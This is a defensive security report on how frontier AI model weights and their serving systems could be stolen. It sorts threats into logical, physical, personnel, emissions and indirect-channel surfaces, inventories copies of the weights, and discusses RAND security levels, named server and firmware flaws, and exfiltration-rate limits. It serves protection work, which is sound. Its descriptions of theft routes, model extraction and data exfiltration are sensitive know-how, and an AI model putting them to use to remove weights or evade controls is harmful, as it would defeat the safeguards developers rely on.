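# Attack surfaces of frontier AI model weights and the systems that serve them

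## Model weights, serving systems and the five classes of attack surface

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer runs a training program over a large body of data, and the program gradually adjusts the numbers until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, the file is among the most valuable things the developer owns. Customers reach the model through a serving system, which is the hardware, software and networks that load the weights and answer requests. A large service keeps the weights loaded on many machines at once.

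RAND, an American policy research organisation, singled out the weights for protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that make a frontier model expensive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids the expense of developing the model but still needs hardware to run it. RAND estimated that running the model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

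### Size, readability and permanence

The size of the file depends on how many parameters (individual learned numbers) the model has and how many bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte each, or 2 TB at two bytes each. RAND expected this size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time, can work only because the file is so large. The techniques used to build a model don't have this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to security experts, a major research idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

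Encryption protects the weights on a disk or while they cross a network, but weights under ordinary encryption must be decrypted before use. To answer a request, an accelerator (the specialised chip that runs the model) multiplies numbers that represent the request by the weights, layer after layer, and multiplying by encrypted values would give meaningless results. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size. The weights therefore remain in readable form inside the accelerator for as long as it is serving the model.

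The strictest published design, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a preliminary draft for defence against the most capable states. It calls for data to be encrypted when it enters and leaves the accelerator, and readable only inside it. It still calls for tamper protection around the chip's memory, because data there "exists unencrypted during computation".

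Theft of model weights is permanent because the file works without any system the developer controls. The developer cannot cancel it the way a bank cancels a stolen card. The thief can copy the file without limit, run it without restrictions or monitoring, and train it further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the thief gains an "immediate, deployable capability" that requires no further research. The stolen model stays just as capable even if the developer later trains a better one. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

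### Surface, vector and path

Security engineers call the places where such a theft could begin the *attack surface*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this in its glossary as every point on the edge of a system, of one of its components or of its surroundings where an attacker can "try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. The definition is broader than a break-in because it includes extracting data from outside without ever entering.

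An attack vector is a way of using a point on that surface. RAND listed 38 vectors for stealing weights, in nine categories, counting only steps that directly bring an attacker closer to the file. An attack path is a chain of vectors from the attacker's starting point to the weights and out again. A path can start far from the goal. In the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, the attackers first used a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released.

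Closing one attack path leaves the others open. RAND gives the example of a company that has comprehensive security but has forgotten a less protected copy of the weights, which a thief would steal instead. For the same reason, spending more on defenses against malicious code does not prevent bribery or burglary.

### Five classes and one sorting rule

A defender who wants to find every path needs to divide the attack surface without leaving gaps. This report divides it into five classes and assigns each case to a class based only on what the attacker must have at the point of contact.

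| Class | What the attacker must have at the point of contact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical surface | A network connection, a credential or running code that reaches the system | A flaw in server software that nobody has updated |
| Physical surface | The hardware itself, at any time from manufacture to disposal | A storage drive missing from a data centre |
| Personnel surface | A person with legitimate access, whether willing, pressured, deceived or planted | A bribed engineer |
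| Emissions surface | A sensor in range of unintended signals such as radio waves, power-line fluctuation, sound or light | A receiver that picks up radio leakage from a cable |
| Indirect channel | Ordinary use of the service or a share of its hardware, and a way to measure what comes back | A customer who infers properties of the model from many answers |

The rule is based on the point of contact because that is where a defence has to be placed. The attacker's identity, the motive and the damage don't affect the classification. Three borderline cases show how the rule works.

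Attacks that use a chip's power consumption can fall into different classes. The electricity a chip draws varies with its work, so a record of the draw can reveal information about the computation. An attacker who measures it with a sensor on the supply line outside the machine uses the emissions surface. This requires proximity and equipment, and the defences are filtering, shielding and distance. Many chips also make their power readings available to software. An attacker who gets these readings through an ordinary program on the same machine uses an indirect channel. He needs a share of the hardware but no sensor, and he can be on another continent. The defence is to withhold the readings or make them coarser. If he must first break into an administrator's account, the break-in belongs to the logical surface and the path has two points of contact. RAND groups leaked emanations and other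 side channels (routes that exploit a by-product of computation) into a single vector, which is reasonable for a list of threats but does not determine which defence to use.

A false login page that tricks an employee into typing a password also involves two contacts. The attacker first deceives a person with legitimate access, on the personnel surface, and then uses the password on the logical surface. RAND classes social engineering, the general name for such deception, as a way of compromising credentials, alongside password cracking. Separating the two contacts shows that the attack can be stopped at either one, by an employee who recognises and reports the approach or by a login that requires a hardware key the attacker does not have.

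RAND lists supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker works through a supplier, as a separate category. The sorting rule divides them among several classes. Altering a server board on its way to the data centre requires having the board, so it is a physical attack even if the board later sends data over a network. Hiding malicious code in a free software library requires only a way to publish code that the developer's machines will run, so it is a logical attack. Bribing a supplier's technician is a personnel attack. Expert ratings that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered support the split. The experts rated software supply-chain attacks as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, and hardware compromise as much harder for weak attackers, who lack physical access, manufacturing contacts or a lasting presence. Those ratings concern the theft of research ideas, but the difference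 in what the attacker must have also applies to weights.

Under this rule, one incident can appear under several classes, so a tally by class will count some incidents more than once. RAND's nine categories follow no single rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that some group attack vectors by target, some by method and some by the access required, depending on which is most useful in practice. That approach suits a catalogue of known techniques, but a defender searching a particular system for gaps is better off asking the same question at every point.

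### Where the classes come from

The five classes are an assembly. Neither of the two NIST publications behind them prints the five as a list.

One of the two is *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), a guide to building secure systems published as NIST Special Publication 800-160. It sorts protective measures by whether the machine, people or the physical environment provides them. These three sources correspond roughly to the logical, personnel and physical surfaces. The idea is much older. The guide quotes the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Defense Science Board that called for combining hardware, software, communications, physical, personnel and administrative safeguards and warned that "software safeguards alone are not sufficient".

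The rest comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures grouped into families. Its access control family covers logical matters such as accounts, remote access and the flow of information between systems. Physical protection and personnel security have their own families, while electromagnetic emanations and covert channels each have a control within a broader family. A covert channel carries information by a means not intended for communication, usually with a cooperating sender inside the system. The class of indirect channels is broader because it also includes attacks that need no accomplice, such as an outsider timing a server's answers. Treating emissions and indirect channels as full classes is therefore a choice, and the case for it is that each requires something different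 of the attacker and calls for a different defence.

Thiergart and colleagues divide the subject differently. Their draft is an overlay on SP 800-53 that states only what the strictest level adds or changes, and it organises its architecture into network, physical, machine, personnel and supply-chain security. They treat protection against emanations as part of the building. Their scheme is compatible with the five classes, but the same measure may appear under a different name in each.

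Discussions of protection at this level regularly use two terms from government practice. An authorisation boundary is the line around the components that one responsible official has assessed and accepted as a single system. An accredited environment is a facility or system that a designated authority has inspected against a standard and approved for sensitive information. Intelligence Community Directive 705 is the United States standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues adopt part of it for AI facilities, but make the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority.

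### Grades of attacker and grades of protection

Defenders can use the classes to decide where to look for weaknesses, but how strong the defence must be depends on the attacker. RAND defined five grades of attackers' operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions unchanged.

| Grade | Typical operation | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position |
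|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
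| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

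The grades measure operations rather than countries. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few targets they want most. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it. OC3 covers both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs, which have little in common, but RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's figures for OC5 of about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion.

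Security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to the grades of attacker. They are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also implemented the measures for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | What the system should achieve | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts | Access control and logs for sensitive assets, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
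| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Software interfaces that make copying the weights hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading state institutions | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

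RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop the attacks each level covers, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

RAND based these levels on expert judgement. It asked about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. It then assigned each measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1, and adjusted the assignments after further consultation. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals and insiders can overlook them.

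The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also had reason to suspect that its scores were too low for the strongest attackers, because national security specialists told its researchers that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

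## Listing every copy of the weights and what can reach it

RAND's security levels apply to a whole system, so a defender cannot grade a system without knowing which machines hold the weights. The first task is to list every copy and record where it is, who administers the machine, whether the copy is encrypted, who holds the key and which classes of attack surface reach it. From SL2 onwards, RAND wants companies to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this.

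### Four zones and one request

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) can guide this inventory. NIST published the draft as Special Publication 800-239 in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It covers only the computing environment, not the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain or the staff.

The map has four zones. The access zone connects the data centre to outside networks, the computing zone contains the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds training data and saved models. Administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

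A customer's question first reaches the AI gateway, a program in the access zone that receives requests for the model. The access zone checks the customer's credentials. The gateway enforces usage limits, screens the text and passes it to a server in the computing zone that has spare capacity and has already loaded the weights. The server's accelerators produce the answer one token at a time, reading the weights from memory for each token. They also store intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

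The data storage zone may supply documents for the model to consult, but the server does not need to fetch the weights again because it loaded them at startup. Software in the management zone logs the exchange and looks for signs of attack. The answer then returns through the gateway, which can also screen it.

Only the question and the answer have to pass through the access zone. The weights belong in the storage and computing zones, so a copy anywhere else needs an explanation. One legitimate explanation is that the developer is sending the weights to another site through a data transfer node, a machine in the access zone that moves large files between the data centre and outside systems. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may also run inside the computing zone, for example to serve AI agents. This weakens the separation between zones, because software that accepts outside requests then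 shares a zone with the weights.

### How an AI data centre differs from a supercomputer

Guo and Tomlinson took the four zones from NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing, which scientists use for simulations. Scientists log in to a supercomputer through its access zone to submit their work and collect the results. An AI data centre also answers requests from outside applications and exchanges more data with outside systems, so its access zone is more exposed and its management zone has more to monitor.

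A developer may keep copies of the same model at several precisions, because AI accelerators increasingly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers instead of the 32-bit or 64-bit numbers used in scientific computing. AI data centres rely on object storage, which keeps each file as a unit with its own identifier and offers two basic operations, storing and retrieving. An account with permission to retrieve the weights can fetch all of them.

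Hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly. Training programs therefore save frequent checkpoints, which are snapshots they can resume from, and each one contains a complete set of weights. Operators may divide accelerators among several customers, which means another customer's program can run on the same hardware as the model.

### From the last checkpoint to the retired disk

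The table is ordered by the stages of a model's life cycle. Its entries describe typical arrangements, so a defender has to check each one against the actual system.

| Stop | Who administers the machine | Are the weights encrypted? | Classes that reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last training checkpoint | Training engineers, and the cloud provider's staff if the machines are rented | On disk, if the developer has turned encryption on | Logical, physical, personnel |
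| Long-term storage | Storage engineers and the provider's staff | Yes | Logical, physical, personnel |
| Compression to lower precision | Engineers who prepare releases | Not while the program runs | All five |
| Distribution to regions and providers | Network staff at both ends | Yes, while in transit | Logical, physical, personnel |
| Host memory (the server's ordinary memory) | Server administrators, the provider's staff and whoever controls the management network | No, unless the machine uses confidential computing | All five |
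| Accelerator memory | The same people | Not during computation | All five |
| Backups | A backup team or an outside supplier | Usually | Logical, physical, personnel |
| Evaluation copies | Researchers or outside testers | Not while in use | All five |
| Retired disks | Technicians and a disposal contractor | Only if the disk was encrypted in service | Physical, personnel |

Encryption protects a copy only as well as the company protects the key. RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2, where a key management system must also hold the keys. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so an egress limit designed to slow the theft of a terabyte would not stop the theft of a key. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak complete weights through stray signals, but an attacker could obtain a key that way. Experts also told RAND that people in operations or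 legal roles may have emergency access to every key, even in systems with several layers of defence. The inventory should therefore include the keys and everyone who can use them.

Storage credentials need the same attention. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data through an access token, a string of characters that grants access to cloud storage. The token gave access to more files than its creators intended, including backups of employees' computers that contained passwords and keys.

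Compressing a model creates a second complete one. The program reads the original file and writes a smaller one, and both remain on the machine unless someone deletes the working files. A thief can also copy the smaller file out in less time under a given egress limit.

Some administrators with access to host memory are easy to overlook. Servers commonly contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that staff use to monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system, can change the machine's firmware (its built-in low-level software) and start-up settings, and connects to the management zone over its own network. Guo and Tomlinson list insecure remote interfaces and leaked credentials among the controller's known weaknesses. Anyone who controls its network is in effect an administrator of the server, even without an account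 on it.

Data can remain in an accelerator's memory after a program ends. Unless the operator clears it, the next customer on the same hardware may be able to read it. RAND cites one such flaw, LeftoverLocals, which researchers disclosed in January 2024, and notes that the exposed memory might include model weights.

### Sorting RAND's 38 vectors

Once the copies are listed, RAND's 38 attack vectors are a useful check on what can reach them. The table sorts the vectors by point of contact. RAND did not sort them this way, so the placements are judgements based on its descriptions and examples. Some vectors can make contact in more than one class and are counted in each, so the table has 55 entries.

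| RAND's category | Vectors | Logical | Physical | Personnel | Emissions | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
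| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Only two categories of attack fall entirely within one class. Running unauthorised code is always a logical attack, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, always works through people with legitimate access.

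The category "Nontrivial access to data or networks" has only three attack vectors, but they reach all five classes. An attacker who wants data from an isolated network might infect a USB stick that an employee later carries inside, visit the machine in person, or manipulate staff into connecting it to another network. Malicious code already inside can send data out as ultrasound through a computer's speakers. The category also includes side channels through a processor cache that several cloud customers share.

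The AI-specific category includes vectors that require very different kinds of access. Some exploit flaws in machine learning software, while model extraction (working out the weights from many of the model's answers) and model distillation (training an imitation on those answers) require only ordinary use of the service. The physical access category also includes attacks on software, such as those that open a digital lock or disable a camera.

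A vector can fit more than one class because it can involve several contacts or offer a choice between them, so the classes work better as questions to ask about each copy than as categories for sorting vectors. The number of vectors in a class also doesn't indicate its risk. RAND divides the exploitation of software flaws into four vectors, according to how hard the flaws are to obtain, but puts radio, power, sound and light leakage into one. A defender who set priorities by counting vectors would neglect emissions because of how RAND grouped them.

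One attack vector directly concerns the inventory: what RAND calls "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND's examples are of different kinds. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million veterans and military personnel. Attackers obtained Uber's user data from backups in an environment less secure than its main systems. Nobody monitors a forgotten copy, and it can be exposed on any attack surface.

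Each additional copy also adds to the work of protecting the weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors, for a company to introduce in steps over six to twelve months. A company that keeps weights in twenty places has to apply the relevant controls in each of them.

### An invented example with three cloud providers

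The company and all the figures in this example are invented. The company has a model with one trillion parameters, which takes up 2 terabytes (TB) in its original form. Customers use a compressed version of 1 TB. The company rents machines from three cloud providers, in two regions each, with 40 machines per region. Each machine has eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, or 1,536 GB in total, so one machine can hold the whole compressed model with 536 GB left for working data.

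A copy here means any place from which someone could take a complete set of weights. The count excludes the brief copies in host memory while a machine loads the model. It treats all local disks in one region as a single storage location and includes each administrator once.

| Place | Storage locations | Full copies | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training storage, with the final checkpoint and four earlier ones | 1 | 5 | 20 |
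| Working storage for compression, with the original and the result | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Regional storage | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| Local disks of the serving machines | 6 | 240 | 150 |
| Accelerator memory of the serving machines | 0 | 240 | The same 150 |
| Backups | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Evaluation and research | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Retired disks awaiting destruction | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 22 | 510 | 260 |

A diagram of this service would probably show only 7 of the 22 locations, the training storage and the six regional stores. The company did not hire 194 of the 260 administrators and may not be able to vet them. Of these, 180 work for the providers (30 on regional storage and 150 on the serving machines), five are outside testers and nine work for disposal contractors. The 30 storage staff see only encrypted files if the company alone holds the keys, but the 150 who look after the serving machines work close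 to readable weights.

The company can shorten the list in five steps.

| Change | Storage locations left | Full copies left | Administrators left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 22 | 510 | 260 |
| Delete the earlier checkpoints and compress the model within training storage | 21 | 505 | 252 |
| Give evaluators a restricted interface instead of a copy | 18 | 502 | 227 |
| Load serving machines from regional storage straight into memory, and destroy the retired disks | 9 | 250 | 218 |
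| Keep one backup instead of two | 8 | 249 | 215 |
| Use one provider in two regions for all 240 machines | 4 | 245 | 95 |

Consolidation reduces the stored copies from 270 to 5. It removes none of the 240 copies in accelerator memory, because their number depends on how many customers the service must answer at once. Those are also the copies that the hardware needs in readable form. After consolidation, most of the remaining work is in the computing zone and the management network that controls it.

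The shorter list has drawbacks. A machine without a local copy must fetch 1 TB every time it restarts, which takes 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If all 120 machines in a region restarted together at that speed, regional storage would have to supply 1.5 TB per second. With only one provider, a single outage or break-in to the management network could also affect every machine.

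RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter form of consolidation, in facilities that only run trained models and aim to meet SL5. They have strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND thinks the facilities can be built with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would not suit most commercial services.

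### Copies that are easy to miss

RAND considers five environments in which a company must protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and deployment on another organisation's premises. Comparing an inventory with these five can reveal gaps. The invented company's list has no entry for internal use or for other organisations' premises, and either could hold more copies.

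*Partner copies* are those held on other organisations' premises. The partner's staff administer the machines, make their own backups and retire their own disks. One agreement can therefore create copies at most of the same stages as at the developer, so the developer needs the partner's inventory as well as its own.

*Debugging dumps* are copies of host memory that the operating system may write to disk when a serving program crashes, so that engineers can find the fault. A dump made while the model is loading can contain weights in readable form, and an automatic reporting tool may send it to a support system with much weaker protection.

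*Fine-tuned variants* are versions of a model that someone has trained further for a particular task or customer. Some fine-tuning methods store only a small set of adjustments, which are of little use without the original model. Others produce a complete new set of weights, which is as valuable to a thief as the original. Storing five complete variants in each of the invented company's six regional stores would add 30 copies, not counting any loaded onto machines.

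Leftover checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies cause similar trouble because people forget they exist. At SL2, RAND accepts researchers making untracked copies inside the company's network, provided the company either blocks copies that break its storage rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, weights may exist only in a few centrally managed locations, and employees cannot freely make more copies.

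Security tools often look for duplicate files by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the contents of its weight files and therefore their fingerprints, so a search for exact matches finds only unaltered copies. Searching for unexpectedly large files or groups of files finds more copies, and a cloud provider's storage bill can reveal a terabyte of unlisted data.

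## The logical surface: software, credentials and network egress

Several layers of software surround every copy of the weights in use, and staff or customers can reach most of those layers over a network. A defender can examine the layers in order, starting with the one that first receives a customer's request. For each layer, the defender needs to know what an attacker who controlled it could reach, and which safeguards would remove or limit that access.

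### From the gateway to the accelerator

An attacker who takes over the AI gateway can read customers' questions and the model's answers, and can send requests to the model. The attacker cannot read the weights from there as long as the inference server, which loads the weights and computes the answers, accepts only text and returns only tokens. The gateway needs no credentials for storage or for the management zone, so the simplest protection is to give it none. Guo and Tomlinson list authentication problems, poor inventories of interfaces and configuration mistakes among the main weaknesses of AI gateways. An interface missing from the inventory is especially dangerous because it may let requests reach the inference server while bypassing the usage limits and logs. For sufficiently capable models, RAND rules out such bypasses from SL3 onwards.

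The inference server holds the whole model in memory, along with the requests of every customer it is serving. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server (CVE-2025-23319 and two related CVEs). An error message revealed the name of an internal memory area, and the server accepted that name in outside requests without checking that the sender was allowed to use it. An attacker without a login could take over the server and steal the models on it. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

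Updates fix only reported flaws, so the server should also run less code and have fewer connections to limit the damage from unreported ones. At SL3, RAND wants any code that accesses the weights to offer only simple functions and use as little third-party code as possible. Network rules can also allow the server to open connections only to the gateway and the logging system, which leaves an intruder few places to send a terabyte of weights.

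Inference servers often run in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine, though they all share one operating system. Orchestration software such as Kubernetes decides which machine runs each container. An attacker who breaks out of a container reaches the host machine and any other customers' containers on it. Control of the orchestration software lets an attacker run programs on any machine in the cluster, including those that hold the weights.

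In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a container escape flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to accelerators. A helper program with full privileges on the machine accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could take control of the machine and, on shared hardware, reach other customers' data and models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. The danger was greatest for cloud providers that run containers supplied by strangers. RAND's SL3 avoids that situation by requiring weights and their keys to stay on dedicated devices that are not shared with other organisations or less secure programs.

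The operating system controls accelerators through programs called drivers, which run with very high privileges. An attacker who controls a driver may be able to read the weights in accelerator memory. Guo and Tomlinson say that accelerators, including their firmware and drivers, often lack sufficient monitoring. RAND calls for auditing the code behind all hardware at SL4, and has described graphics processors and network cards as a particularly large gap. Companies can't do without drivers, so they have to load only signed ones, clear accelerator memory between jobs and install updates quickly.

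In 2024, RAND set deadlines of 21 days for security updates to production systems at SL2 and seven days for critical updates at SL3. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, so seven days may now be too long for software that outsiders can reach. Faster updates also have drawbacks, because the company must take machines out of service to install them and has less time to test for faults.

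### Firmware and management controllers

Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. It runs below the operating system, where many security tools cannot detect it. An attacker who installs it through the baseboard management controller can therefore keep access to a server for a long time.

In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to several server makers. An attacker who could reach the controller's remote interface could bypass its login and then control the server, install malicious firmware or damage the hardware. AMI released a fix that month, but server makers had to build it into their own updates before customers could install it. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of flaws that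 attackers are known to have used.

The main control is a separate management network that neither the internet nor ordinary staff computers can reach. Administrators enter it through a few monitored machines, using hardware keys. Because such a network can still fail, Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even when an attacker fully controls the host server.

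### Storage permissions, staff credentials and the build pipeline

Because an account with retrieval rights can fetch the whole weight file, the company should give those rights only to serving machines, each for one model and only while loading it. RAND's SL3 bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Deliberate copying, for example to set up a new data centre, needs approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies.

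A stolen staff credential lets the thief do whatever the employee could do. From SL2 upward, RAND requires hardware keys for sensitive actions, and staff must use the key again for each action or after a short period such as 60 seconds. At SL3, nobody has persistent access, and permissions lapse unless renewed. Short-lived credentials help most when a password or token has leaked into a log, a backup or code, because it will probably have expired by the time a thief finds it. They help less against an attacker who is already on an employee's computer and can use each new credential as it arrives.

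The service that issues these credentials then becomes a critical system. If it fails, engineers may be unable to log in to repair it. An attacker who controls it can issue credentials for any system that accepts them. The service belongs in the inventory with the systems that hold encryption keys.

The build pipeline is the set of programs that turns source code into the software the servers run. An attacker who controls it can put code on every serving machine at the next release, and that code will carry the company's valid signature. He may not need to enter the company to do this. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that used a malicious package among the outside components of PyTorch, a framework many AI developers use. They also report that in 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in public repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers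 share software and models.

For SL4, RAND asks that all software meet level 3 of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification for recording how and where someone built a program. RAND notes that SLSA does not cover a program's dependencies, the outside components it uses, so the company has to check each of them separately. SLSA also offers no protection if the supplier's source code was malicious to begin with. SL3 also includes keeping a protected reference copy of all security-relevant software and frequently comparing the running versions with it. This can reveal changes made after the build, but not a malicious component that was already in the reference copy, because the two versions will match.

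### Few interfaces, signed code and a second approval

Much work on a model doesn't require anyone to read its weights. Customers need only its outputs, and engineers who fine-tune it can often manage with two functions, one that runs the forward pass and one that runs the backward pass. One of RAND's options at SL3 is to offer only such functions, after the security team has certified that they are difficult to abuse. The team needs to consider repeated calls, because a program could use a function that returns a single weight to extract all of them.

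Researchers who study a model's inner workings need more freedom. RAND would let them run any code on a machine that limits how much data comes out, or work without an output limit on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. It suggests at most 100 people for the first arrangement and 50 for the second, with no more than 20 able to copy the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Restricted interfaces make the number matter less, since someone who can only call a certified function poses less risk than someone who can read the file. But popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model produces its answers) need full access to the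 weights, so a company that restricts its interfaces would have to rebuild those tools or confine them to the isolated room.

Code signing helps defend against an attacker who has already placed a program on the machine. A digital signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since. Under an allow-by-exception policy, the machine runs only approved programs. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. The company would then have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

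The policy does not remove flaws from approved software, and a company that used Triton would have had it on its approved list. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that some operations are safe individually but can leak data when an attacker runs them in a particular sequence. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Their draft suggests either using firmware to enforce an approved order of operations or combining many small operations into larger ones and verifying each larger operation as a whole.

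Two-person approval is a technical control only if software enforces it. At SL3, RAND calls for two-person approval of all changes to sensitive code, with no "force submit" feature or direct file access that could bypass it. An attacker who has compromised two employees' computers could still propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to see the change and block it.

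For operations on the weights themselves, Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two people to come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. A company can enforce the two-person rule cryptographically by splitting a key between two people so that neither part works alone. In the underlying control, NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and cautions against requiring two people where safety may depend on an immediate response. The main drawback of the measure is delay, especially at night or during an outage. It also provides no protection if a tired colleague approves everything.

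### The Weight Enclave

Thiergart and colleagues combine these controls in a design they call the Weight Enclave. The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, though it may link several data centres and offices over encrypted lines. The enclaves inside it contain the machines that need direct access to the protected models for training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and answering requests. Everything else stays outside the enclaves, including less capable models and research experiments run by AI models.

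Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Staff cannot open an interactive session there to write and run a few lines of code at a time, which is how many researchers normally work. They can do this elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments with few privileges. Code and requests enter the enclave, and results leave it, through controlled connections.

The draft's section on communications protection includes the outbound limit under SC-7(10), the control for preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave. Unlike monitoring, the cap works even if nobody notices the theft. The draft treats it as the last barrier, after traffic analysis, searches for hidden messages and other detection measures. It leaves the permitted rate to be set in later work.

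Each enclave must be in a single building complex, and two enclaves may not have a direct network connection. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites would normally exchange very large amounts of data throughout training. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest a form of training in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day. They list the problem among their main open questions.

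### How long a theft would take

The calculation behind an egress limit is simple:

time to leave = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Network rates are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a 1 TB file contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it out of the network takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second.

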